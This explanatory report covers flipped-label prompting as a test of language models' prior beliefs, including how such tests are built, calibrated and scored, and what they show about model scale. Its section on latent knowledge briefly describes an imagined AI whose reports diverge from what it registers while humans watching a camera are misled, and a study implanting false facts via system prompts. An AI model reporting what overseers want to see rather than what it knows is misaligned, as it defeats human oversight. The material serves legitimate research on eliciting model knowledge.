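# Flipped-label prompting as a test of what language models already believe

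## What is flipped-label prompting, and why might it reveal what a model believes?

Flipped-label prompting is a method for testing language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher gives the model a short series of examples with the labels swapped, so that every favourable film review is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". The researcher then adds a new review without a label and records which label the model gives it. If the model gives the flipped label, it has followed the examples, but if it gives the correct one, it has probably drawn on something it learned in training. Researchers have mostly used the test to study how models learn from examples. It is much less settled whether the test also provides evidence about what a model already takes to be true.

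### Text prediction and learning from examples

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model learns to do this in pre-training. Developers feed it the start of a passage, compare its prediction with the real next token, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the real token would get a slightly higher probability next time. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on tasks phrased as instructions.

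A model can take on a new task without any change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples into the prompt of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and found that it could often continue the series correctly. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. Using examples in the prompt this way is called in-context learning, and each example, an input with its label, is called a demonstration or "shot". The label is usually an ordinary word that appeared many times in the model's training data, in contexts that fit its meaning.

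Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises a task from its training. Wrong labels are a way to investigate that question.

### One prompt in four versions

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, made the test well known, and the review fragments below come from a prompt in its appendix. The first four rows are demonstrations, each of which would appear in the prompt as something like "Review: trashy time. Sentiment: negative". The fifth row is the test review. The prompt ends after its "Sentiment:", and the model has to continue from there.

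| Review | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Random labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trashy time" | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| "carries you along in a torrent of emotion" | positive | negative | positive | bar |
| "falls flat as a spoof" | negative | positive | negative | foo |
| "charm, cultivation and devotion" | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year" | ? | ? | ? | ? |
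| *Answer from the semantic prior alone* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Answer from the input–label mapping alone* | positive | negative | a guess | bar |

The last two rows describe two imaginary models. The first relies entirely on its semantic prior, the tendency, learned in training, to connect an input with the label word that fits its meaning. It calls the children's film "positive" however the demonstrations assign the labels "positive" and "negative". When the labels are "foo" and "bar", it can only guess, because neither word fits a good review better than the other. The second model relies entirely on the input–label mapping, the rule that connects inputs to labels in the demonstrations. It handles "foo" and "bar" correctly, and it answers "negative" under flipped labels. Under random labels it can only guess, because labels assigned by coin toss follow no rule.

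Real models fall somewhere between the two. Resistance means that a model keeps giving the true label after flipped demonstrations, and override means that it gives the flipped label clearly more often than chance. A model that splits its answers evenly shows neither, because the demonstrations have weakened its prior without replacing it.

Flipped and random labels both put wrong labels in the prompt, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes them by what the researcher expects of the model. Random labels test whether the model still gives the true answer despite the noise, while flipped labels give it a new, consistent rule to pick up. Unrelated labels can also carry meaning. When Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used digits as labels in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, they found that even "0" leans towards "negative", so they drew a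 new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

### Why wrong labels are more informative than right ones

With correct labels, both imaginary models answer "positive", so a right answer doesn't show where it came from. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models often don't learn the task from the demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones generally lowered performance by no more than five percentage points, across 26 datasets and models of up to 175 billion parameters. Demonstrations still helped compared with having none, mostly by showing the model the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the format, while the pairing of labels with inputs contributed little.

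Random labels can therefore show that a model did not need the mapping from inputs to labels, but not what it would do if that mapping were reversed, because random labels don't consistently favour the false answer.

Pan and colleagues give a definition that makes the advantage of flipping exact. They distinguish task learning, in which the model acquires a new mapping from the pairs, from task recognition, in which it works out from the general look of the demonstrations which familiar task this is and then applies what it learned in training. If only task recognition is at work, then

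$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here *x*<sub>test</sub> is the new review, and the *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. The left side is the probability of answering *y* given the input-label pairs, while the right side is the probability given the inputs and labels without information about which label belongs to which input.

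The correct and flipped columns of the table contain the same four reviews and two labels of each kind. Flipping changes only which label is paired with which review. By the equation, a model that merely recognises the task should answer "positive" with the same probability in both cases (setting aside the order of the labels, to which real models can be sensitive). Any difference in that probability measures how much the pairing affects the model's answer. The comparison isolates the effect of the pairing only when the two classes are equally common in the demonstrations, because otherwise flipping also changes how often each label word appears.

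A model has to tell good reviews from bad to consistently answer "negative" for the good ones and "positive" for the bad ones, so override does not show ignorance. The model has to make the same distinction as one that resists the flipped labels, but it then gives the opposite answer.

### What "belief" means for a language model

For this test, a belief is a stable disposition to treat something as true, which an observer infers from a model's behaviour or internal states. This is close to the philosophical view called dispositionalism. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), dispositionalists think that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some of them include a disposition to have conscious experiences, which the definition used here doesn't require.

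Some writers reject any talk of belief in these systems. Murray Shanahan, for instance, argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, not for truth, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. A text predictor might do the same. They consider it an empirical question whether any model does, and they propose to judge a candidate internal representation of truth by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use criterion requires that the model draw on the representation in producing its output, which rules out information that is present in the network but unused.

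There is now some behavioural evidence that the notion of belief helps predict what models say. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to estimate its degree of belief about each case, as a single number, and then predicted its remaining answers from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder treat any one answer as a noisy sign of the underlying belief, and an answer to a flipped-label prompt should be treated the same way, since it is a single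 answer given under unusual conditions.

A model can evidently act on what its prompt contains without any stable change in what it believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to try to convince Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, of false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model used most of these falsehoods in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed. But it often dropped them when directly challenged, and its internal representations of them still differed from those of genuine knowledge. The study did not use flipped labels, but if the result carries over, a model's following flipped labels is only weak evidence that it lacks the true belief. Any stronger evidence about its beliefs would have to come from cases where it resists the flipped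 labels.

### Knowledge that answers do not state

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use, whether or not its answers state it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) explains how training can make a model's answers differ from what it knows. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A false answer in either case does not show that the model lacks the correct information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews several lines of research and concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

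Elicitation is any method for getting a model to reveal what it knows or can do. It is hardest when nobody can check the result. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined AI that guards a diamond. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what a security camera will show. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense register the tampering, but the humans watching the screen see a safe diamond. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it has registered.

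Training a model on easy cases, where people know the answer, may not make it honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different systems would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the same evidence would conclude. Their answers differ only where the human judges would be wrong, and those are the cases people wanted the system for.

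Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy can guarantee an honest agent if it relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They use "latent" to mean hidden from the person asking the question, whether or not the AI observes it directly. The theorem does not show that such training usually fails, and it does not apply directly to flipped-label prompting, which involves no training. But it gives a reason to look for evidence beyond a model's ordinary answers, and the model's behaviour under misleading examples is one possible source.

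Burns and colleagues tried a similar method. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting a model to imitate the errors even if it internally encoded the correct answer. Most of their models were robust to these prompts, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%.

### From resistance to belief

Every demonstration in a flipped prompt supports the false label. If the model still gives the true label on too many test items for luck to explain, the demonstrations cannot have supplied those answers. The weights have not changed since training, so the true answers must come from something the model already had. If that something also shows up under other wordings and other kinds of pressure, it begins to look like a belief.

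It is fairly safe to conclude that the model already had something, but harder to say what it had. The model might resist flipped labels because it could not learn the new rule, rather than because it held a firm belief. A model that ignored the pairings would score as perfectly resistant, however little it knew about the subject. The "foo" and "bar" version partly checks for this, since a model that learns arbitrary labels from demonstrations but does not follow flipped ones can at least learn from pairs.

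Another possibility is that the model reacts to label words rather than facts. "Joy" and "positive" often appear together in ordinary text, and a model that has learned this may resist flipped labels without holding any view about films. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, interprets the behaviour of small models in roughly this way. On this account, demonstrations cannot redefine what a label word means to the model. The model's resistance would then reflect knowledge of English usage, which is very different from knowing whether the diamond is still in the vault.

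The diamond also raises a practical difficulty. A researcher can build a flipped prompt from questions with known answers and end it with a question whose answer nobody knows. But the researcher then cannot tell from the label alone whether the model resisted the examples or followed them.

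## How is a flipped-label test built and scored?

Researchers build flipped-label tests from datasets that people have already labelled, so that they can tell whether a model follows the flipped labels or keeps to the original ones. Their other design choices vary widely, and a score means little unless the reader knows what they were.

### Dataset and flipping rule

The most familiar dataset is SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Jerry Wei and colleagues used it in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, along with six others, including QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates) and ETHOS (online comments that may be hate speech). They dropped two more datasets because even the largest models did very badly on them in many settings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) applied a similar rule in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships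 but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They disregarded a model's results on any task where it did no better than guessing even after correctly labeled demonstrations. Flipped labels can't show whether a model will reverse its answers if it was only guessing to begin with.

To save money, Jerry Wei and colleagues used only 100 test items per dataset, with a different set of demonstrations for each item. With 100 items, the standard error of a score near 50% is about five percentage points, so a score of 45% on one dataset is weak evidence of override.

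With two classes, flipping swaps the labels. With three or more, no label has a single opposite, so researchers usually use a cyclic permutation, replacing each label with the next and the last with the first. In the language inference tasks that Krishna Kumar used, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, drew a new permutation for each prompt and applied it to all the demonstrations in that prompt, so they followed a consistent rule. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, left tasks with more than two labels out of the flipped-label test because they thought it unclear how best to flip them.

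A researcher can also flip only some of the labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues raised the share in steps from 0% to 100%. With two classes, flipping a random half amounts to assigning labels at random. The order of the demonstrations matters too. When Kossen and colleagues changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt, the models' predictions favoured the rule used in the later demonstrations, even after equal numbers of demonstrations of each rule.

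### Demonstrations and instructions

The number of demonstrations varies widely. Jerry Wei and colleagues normally used 16 per class, or 32 for a two-class task, while Krishna Kumar used between one and eight in total. Halawi and colleagues used up to 40 with most of their models. Kossen and colleagues found a way to test every number from zero to the most that fits in the prompt with little compute. A language model computes a prediction at each token it reads, so the probability it gives to the tenth demonstration's label is its prediction after seeing nine demonstrations.

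Setting the number of demonstrations per class also keeps the classes balanced, which matters because models tend to favour the label that appears more often in the prompt. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews this bias and several others. Krishna Kumar instead drew demonstrations at random. If two classes are equally common, a random draw of eight contains four of each only about 27% of the time. Krishna Kumar also cut prompts longer than 2,048 tokens from the left, so a prompt full of long reviews would lose its instruction and earliest demonstrations first.

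An instruction that names the task makes the results harder to interpret. Krishna Kumar's sentiment prompts begin "You are a sentiment classifier" and ask for POS or NEG. This instruction stays the same when the labels are flipped, so it contradicts the demonstrations. A model that answers POS for a good review may be following the instruction, so its answer is weaker evidence about its semantic prior. The default prompts of Jerry Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by marking each item only with "Input" and "Output".

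Instructions can make a sizeable difference to scores. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM-62B, an instruction-tuned Google model, on eleven tasks with unrelated labels, where guessing would score 42.4%. It averaged 57.0% with an instruction and 50.5% without one. Kossen and colleagues used instructions to tell the model about the flip, which improved its predictions at first but eventually stopped helping as they added more demonstrations.

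### Calibrating the label probabilities

A model may lean towards one label word whatever the input. Calibration is an attempt to remove that lean before scoring. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a common method, contextual calibration. The researcher keeps the instruction and demonstrations, replaces the test input with "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Dividing the model's probabilities for a real input by these gives the corrected probabilities, up to rescaling so that they add to one:

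$$P_{\text{corrected}}(y) \propto \frac{P_{\text{raw}}(y)}{P_{\text{N/A}}(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the placeholder input "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. The raw answer for the review is "positive". The correction divides each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A", which gives about 0.86 for "positive" (0.6/0.7) and 1.33 for "negative" (0.4/0.3). The corrected answer is "negative" because "positive" was less probable with the review than with the placeholder.

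Halawi and colleagues used a different correction. On tasks with two classes, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was more probable than that label's median probability across the dataset. This works only if the two classes are about equally common.

Both corrections move the threshold between the labels. According to Gundem and colleagues, most calibration methods do no more than this and cannot reverse the direction of a model's judgements. That is an advantage in a flipped-label test, because the correction should not undo the behaviour under study. Their own method is riskier because it multiplies the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities) by a number learned from the demonstrations, which can be negative. If the demonstrations had flipped labels, the method could reverse the answers of a model that had not followed them, and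 the override would then come from the calibration rather than the model.

### What random and unrelated labels control for

A drop in accuracy after flipped demonstrations could mean that the model followed them or that the inaccurate labels disrupted it. Random labels control for disruption because they remove the rule and leave the rest of the prompt intact. In tests of models that take audio input, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels did not affect how often the models answered in the right format.

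Halawi and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. After 40 demonstrations with permuted labels, its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 with correct labels. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 with half the labels correct and half permuted. Labels that teach no rule can therefore cause about half of the loss, so a researcher who ran only the permuted condition would overstate how much the model had followed the permuted labels.

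Unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" control for a general inability to learn from example pairs. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, did up to 74 points better on SST-2 at learning "foo" and "bar" than at following flipped labels. A general inability to learn from pairs therefore cannot explain its resistance to flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues used the letters A and B as labels and tested both assignments, with A meaning "negative" in one and "positive" in the other. Their models learned both about equally well, which suggests that the letters carried little prior meaning. The models learned these labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones.

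### Two scoring conventions

Some researchers compare the model's answers with the true labels, so a low score means the model has overridden its prior beliefs. Jerry Wei and colleagues do this in one paper. In their example, a model that scores 80% after correct demonstrations would score 20% after flipped ones if it learned to flip its answers perfectly. Other researchers compare the answers with the flipped labels, so a high score means override. Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues do this in another paper, as do Kossen and colleagues. The same behaviour can therefore appear as 20% in one paper and 80% in another.

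With two classes, every valid answer matches either the true label or the flipped one, so the two scores add to 100%. On SST-2, for example, Krishna Kumar reports that after eight flipped demonstrations, Meta's instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label 52.6%.

The sum can fall short if the model's answer is not one of the labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues note that small models sometimes tried to answer the questions in QQP instead of judging whether they were duplicates. Krishna Kumar excludes such answers, which restores the sum but leaves fewer items.

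With more than two classes, the true-label and flipped-label scores need not add to 100%, even if every answer is valid. In AG News, for example, a model sorts articles into four topics. After flipped demonstrations, the Llama model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the flipped topic 20.8% of the time. The other 35.3% of its answers were neither, averaging about 17.7% for each of the two remaining topics. The model chose the flipped topic only slightly more often than the other wrong topics, so most of the lost accuracy did not come from following the flipped rule.

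Scoring against flipped labels can also make a weak method look good. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested several methods on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. With fewer than ten examples, methods that could solve the puzzle but had not yet learned the swap scored below 50%, because their correct answers to the puzzle were marked wrong. A method that was close to guessing therefore seemed to beat them.

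### Why 50% is ambiguous

A score of 50% on a balanced two-class task is the same under either convention, and at least three different behaviours can produce it.

| Behaviour | Share of good reviews called "positive" | Share of bad reviews called "positive" | Answers after new flipped demonstrations | Log-odds of "positive" over "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the model guesses on every review | about half | about half | change unpredictably | near zero |
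| Mixture: the model flips some reviews and not others | about half | about half | mostly stay the same for each review | far from zero in both directions |
| Collapse: the model always answers "positive" | all | all | stay the same | above zero for every review |

Guo and Yuan (2026) studied the last of these, label collapse, in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, and found it in all five models they tested, which had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Collapse can happen even when the labels aren't flipped. Llama-3-8B-Instruct called 91% of the test sentences "positive" after eight correctly labelled demonstrations in alternating order. Krishna Kumar's closely related Llama model scored 92.5% on the same dataset after eight correct demonstrations, with a prompt that named the task. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the contrast doesn't isolate a cause, but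 it suggests that collapse can depend on details of the prompt.

Calibration can show whether a model whose answers have collapsed onto one label still distinguishes the two classes. In 45 collapsed conditions, Guo and Yuan subtracted the average log-odds of the test items from each item's log-odds. This restored a balance of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model still distinguished the classes, but a constant bias towards one word had hidden this. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of the 45. After flipped demonstrations, subtracting the average might reveal either resistance or override.

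Separating confusion from mixture is harder and requires results for individual items. Liu, Yu and He (2024) define two suitable rates in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. One is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the demonstration labels are flipped, and the other is the share of wrong answers that become right. They had GPT-4o and other models write a rule in words from the demonstrations, then used that rule to classify new items. Flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions on a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, but few on the other four datasets.

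These rates show changes in opposite directions, which can cancel out in overall accuracy. But a single comparison cannot separate confusion from mixture, since both would change about half of the answers. To tell them apart, the researcher has to repeat the test with new flipped demonstrations and see whether the same items flip. Repeating the same prompt would give identical answers if the model always outputs its most probable token, as it did in Krishna Kumar's experiments.

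In tasks with more than two classes, a model's errors can also help show whether it is confused or following the demonstrations. A confused model should spread its errors over all the wrong labels, while one that follows the demonstrations should favour the permuted label. Halawi and colleagues found that, across nine datasets, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 flipped demonstrations as at the start, which is good evidence that it was partly following them.

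### How far has a model moved towards full reversal?

Raw scores after flipped demonstrations are hard to compare because models differ in how well they do the task with correct demonstrations. A score of 30% is full reversal for a model that scores 70% after correct demonstrations, but not for one that scores 95%. The measure below is this report's own, not a published metric.

Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be accuracy after correct demonstrations and *A*<sub>1</sub> accuracy after flipped ones, both against the true labels. Suppose that flipping the demonstrations makes the model reverse its answer on a fraction *f* of the items and leaves its other answers unchanged. It will then be right on the unreversed items that it had right before, and on the reversed items that it had wrong:

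$$A_1 = (1-f)A_0 + f(1-A_0)$$

Solving for *f* gives

$$f = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{2A_0 - 1}$$

If the flipped demonstrations change nothing, *f* is 0. If the model reverses every answer, *A*<sub>1</sub> equals 1 − *A*<sub>0</sub> and *f* is 1. A score of 50% always gives an *f* of 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, accuracy was 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones, so

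$$f = \frac{0.925 - 0.474}{2 \times 0.925 - 1} = \frac{0.451}{0.850} \approx 0.53$$

The model has moved a little over half of the way to full reversal.

The derivation assumes two classes and only valid answers. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, and that its preference for either label word stays the same. If these assumptions fail, *f* still summarizes how far the average has moved, but it no longer equals the share of items that flipped. In particular, an *f* of about 0.5 doesn't show that the model consistently reversed half its answers, because a model that guessed on every SST-2 review would get about the same value.

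The formula also becomes unstable when *A*<sub>0</sub> is close to 50%, because the denominator is close to zero, and it has no sensible meaning when *A*<sub>0</sub> is below 50%. Krishna Kumar reports accuracy below 50% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. The model scored 33.6% after one correct demonstration and 33.5% after one flipped one. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so the model seems to have called nearly every pair "different".

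### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations and five random seeds. The table gives the main results, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages. The last column applies the formula for *f* to the two-class tasks.

| Task | No demonstrations: true label | 8 correct: true label | 8 flipped: true label | 8 flipped: flipped label | *f* |
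|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0.53 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0.52 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 0.39 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 0.68 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0.12 |
| MNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | – |
| SNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | – |
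| AG News (topics, 4 classes) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | – |

Krishna Kumar's main evidence that a few demonstrations cannot redefine label words for models of this size is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. The paper defines this rate as the probability that an answer equals the true label and also equals the label that the flipped demonstrations call for:

$$P(\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*))$$

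Here *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the true label, and *φ* is the flipping rule. The rule always changes the label, so no single answer can equal both *y*\* and *φ*(*y*\*). For a good review, the answer would have to be both POS and NEG. The rate is zero by definition, whether a model follows the flipped labels perfectly, ignores them, or guesses at random. The result is therefore not evidence that the models are rigid.

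With two classes, a model can follow the flipped demonstrations more only by losing accuracy, because accuracy and agreement with the flipped labels add to 100%. The paper also treats this unavoidable trade-off as a sign of incoherence. A useful override rate would be how often the model gives the flipped label, which the paper already reports as "prompt alignment".

The accuracy figures suggest that the demonstrations moved the models a long way. On SST-2 the Llama model's accuracy was 86.6% after one flipped demonstration, 76.4% after two, 68.6% after four and 47.4% after eight. It was still falling quickly when the experiment stopped, and other work has found that longer prompts do flip a model with 8 billion parameters. The base version, Llama-3.1-8B, moved further. After eight flipped demonstrations it scored 37.4% on SST-2 and 34.6% on ETHOS, so it gave the flipped label 62.6% and 65.4%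 of the time. Its values of *f* are about 0.65 and 0.81. Neither guessing nor collapse would give 37.4% on a balanced dataset like SST-2, so this is partial override, although Krishna Kumar counts the model as showing none.

Other results in the same tables do show resistance. Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, still scored 81.6% on SST-2 after eight flipped demonstrations, which gives an *f* of about 0.11. On QQP, the flipped demonstrations even raised the Llama model's accuracy well above its score with no demonstrations, probably because they helped it recognise the task. All of these prompts included an instruction that used the labels in their ordinary sense, which may account for some of the resistance.

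The paper also cites the 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues as showing that GPT-3 can eventually flip its labels while smaller models cannot. But that study found that GPT-3 did not flip its labels, since its accuracy never fell below the level of guessing even when every label was flipped.

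## Do larger models resist flipped labels more or less than small ones?

The usual answer is that larger models resist less. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the largest models they tested reversed their answers. Their study followed a dispute in 2022 about whether the pairing of labels with examples affects models' answers at all. Later experiments support part of the 2023 result, but they also found small models that moved a long way towards the flipped labels, and at least one model family in which resistance did not fall steadily with size.

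### The dispute over random labels

Min and colleagues, who found that random labels barely hurt performance, tested six language models ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3. They normally put 16 randomly drawn demonstrations in the prompt and repeated each test with five different draws. Because of limited resources, they tested the two largest models on only six datasets, with three draws each.

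The researchers used every model in two ways. In the direct method, they gave the model the review and compared the probabilities of the possible labels. In the channel method, they gave the model each label and compared how probable the review was after it. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, which in a two-class task is the same as flipping the labels. GPT-J then lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks, but on multiple-choice tasks it kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In both cases it still did better than with no demonstrations.

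A reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), appeared three months later. The researchers used 17 classification datasets, relied mainly on the direct method, and measured plain accuracy, where Min and colleagues had used a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. They varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

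Here *y* is accuracy, *s* is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and the slope *β*<sub>1</sub> is the model's "sensitivity" to correct labels. The average slope was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. At that rate, making all the labels wrong would lower accuracy by 31 points. Random labels in a two-class task, where about half are wrong, would lower it by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues found.

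Individual datasets differed widely from the average. A few had slightly negative slopes, while one hate-speech dataset had a slope of 0.815. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Some of that gap probably comes from label frequencies, because the dataset is unbalanced and swapping its labels makes the rare label the common one. But when the researchers balanced the demonstrations in five unbalanced datasets, the slope still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters).

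The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The slopes were lowest on tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels, and a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several of their models, used directly, did not significantly beat guessing on many datasets. Averaging over such tasks makes labels look unimportant. The channel method, calibration and more detailed instructions also reduced sensitivity to labels in the reply's experiments. Min and colleagues later added that the effect varied by dataset, with a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news sentences.

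Accuracy can also stay the same when a model gives the correct label a lower probability. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer still counts as right. Kossen and colleagues therefore compared log-likelihoods, the average logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label. With random labels in the prompt, LLaMa-2-70B, a base model from Meta, did worse on all nine of their tasks. On SST-2 its average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label dropped to about 60% of its former value.

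Some early evidence from the dispute suggests that larger models resist wrong labels less, even though they have more prior knowledge to draw on. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* tested five models and found that sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-J, then levelled off up to GPT-3, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving. Kossen and colleagues also found that their larger models reacted more strongly to random labels. On SST-2, random labels lowered log-likelihood by 0.20 for Falcon-7B and 0.34 for Falcon-40B.

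### The 2023 result on scale

Jerry Wei and colleagues moved from random labels to fully flipped ones and tested much larger models. The five model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, and its accuracy never fell below random guessing.

They left one of their seven tasks out of the flipping test because it has six classes. The others were SST-2, ETHOS, QQP, financial news (FP), subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), and textual entailment (RTE), where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They also dropped RTE for PaLM because 16 demonstrations per class made the prompt too long. The scores below measure agreement with the true labels.

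| Family | Models and sizes | Average accuracy with every label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | four, with an estimated 350 million to 175 billion parameters | about 50% at the lowest |
| InstructGPT | five, sizes unpublished | 22.5% for text-davinci-002 |
| Codex | three, sizes unpublished | below 50% for the largest |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters | 31% at the lowest |

Text-davinci-002 had scored 90.3% with correct labels, so flipping them lowered its accuracy by 68 points, about 84% of the way to full reversal on the measure *f* from the previous section. Small models' accuracy changed much less as the share of flipped labels rose, and it often stayed at or above 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override semantic priors emerges with scale.

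Sampling error cannot explain a result this large. The standard error is up to five percentage points for one dataset of 100 items, but only about two for an average over six datasets.

It is harder to say how much of the result is due to size. Only the PaLM models allow a clean comparison, because they share training data and procedure and differ only in size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Jerry Wei and colleagues had to assume how the models in each family ranked by size. OpenAI may also have trained some of those models differently, including text-davinci-002, which gave the most striking result.

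GPT-3 complicates the conclusion that large models override their priors. Its largest version, davinci, has about 175 billion parameters, yet Jerry Wei and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models. If behaviour decides which models are large, the conclusion becomes partly circular. Davinci also did no better than guessing on QQP and RTE with correct labels, so flipping those labels could show very little. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both tasks.

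The same problem affects any model that is weak at a task. A model that scores 55% with correct labels would fall only to 45% if it reversed every answer, so its line on a graph would look nearly flat next to that of a large model that falls from 90% to 22%. Small models may therefore appear more resistant than large ones partly because they are worse at the task.

The trend also depends on the task. On SUBJ, flipping the labels lowered accuracy for every model family and size, so even the smallest models followed the demonstrations to some extent. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not explain why this dataset was different.

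### Learning labels that mean nothing

A larger model might follow flipped labels because its semantic prior is weaker or because it is better at learning rules from a prompt. Tests with labels unrelated to the task help separate these explanations. If larger models learn those labels better too, they may follow flipped labels without having weaker priors.

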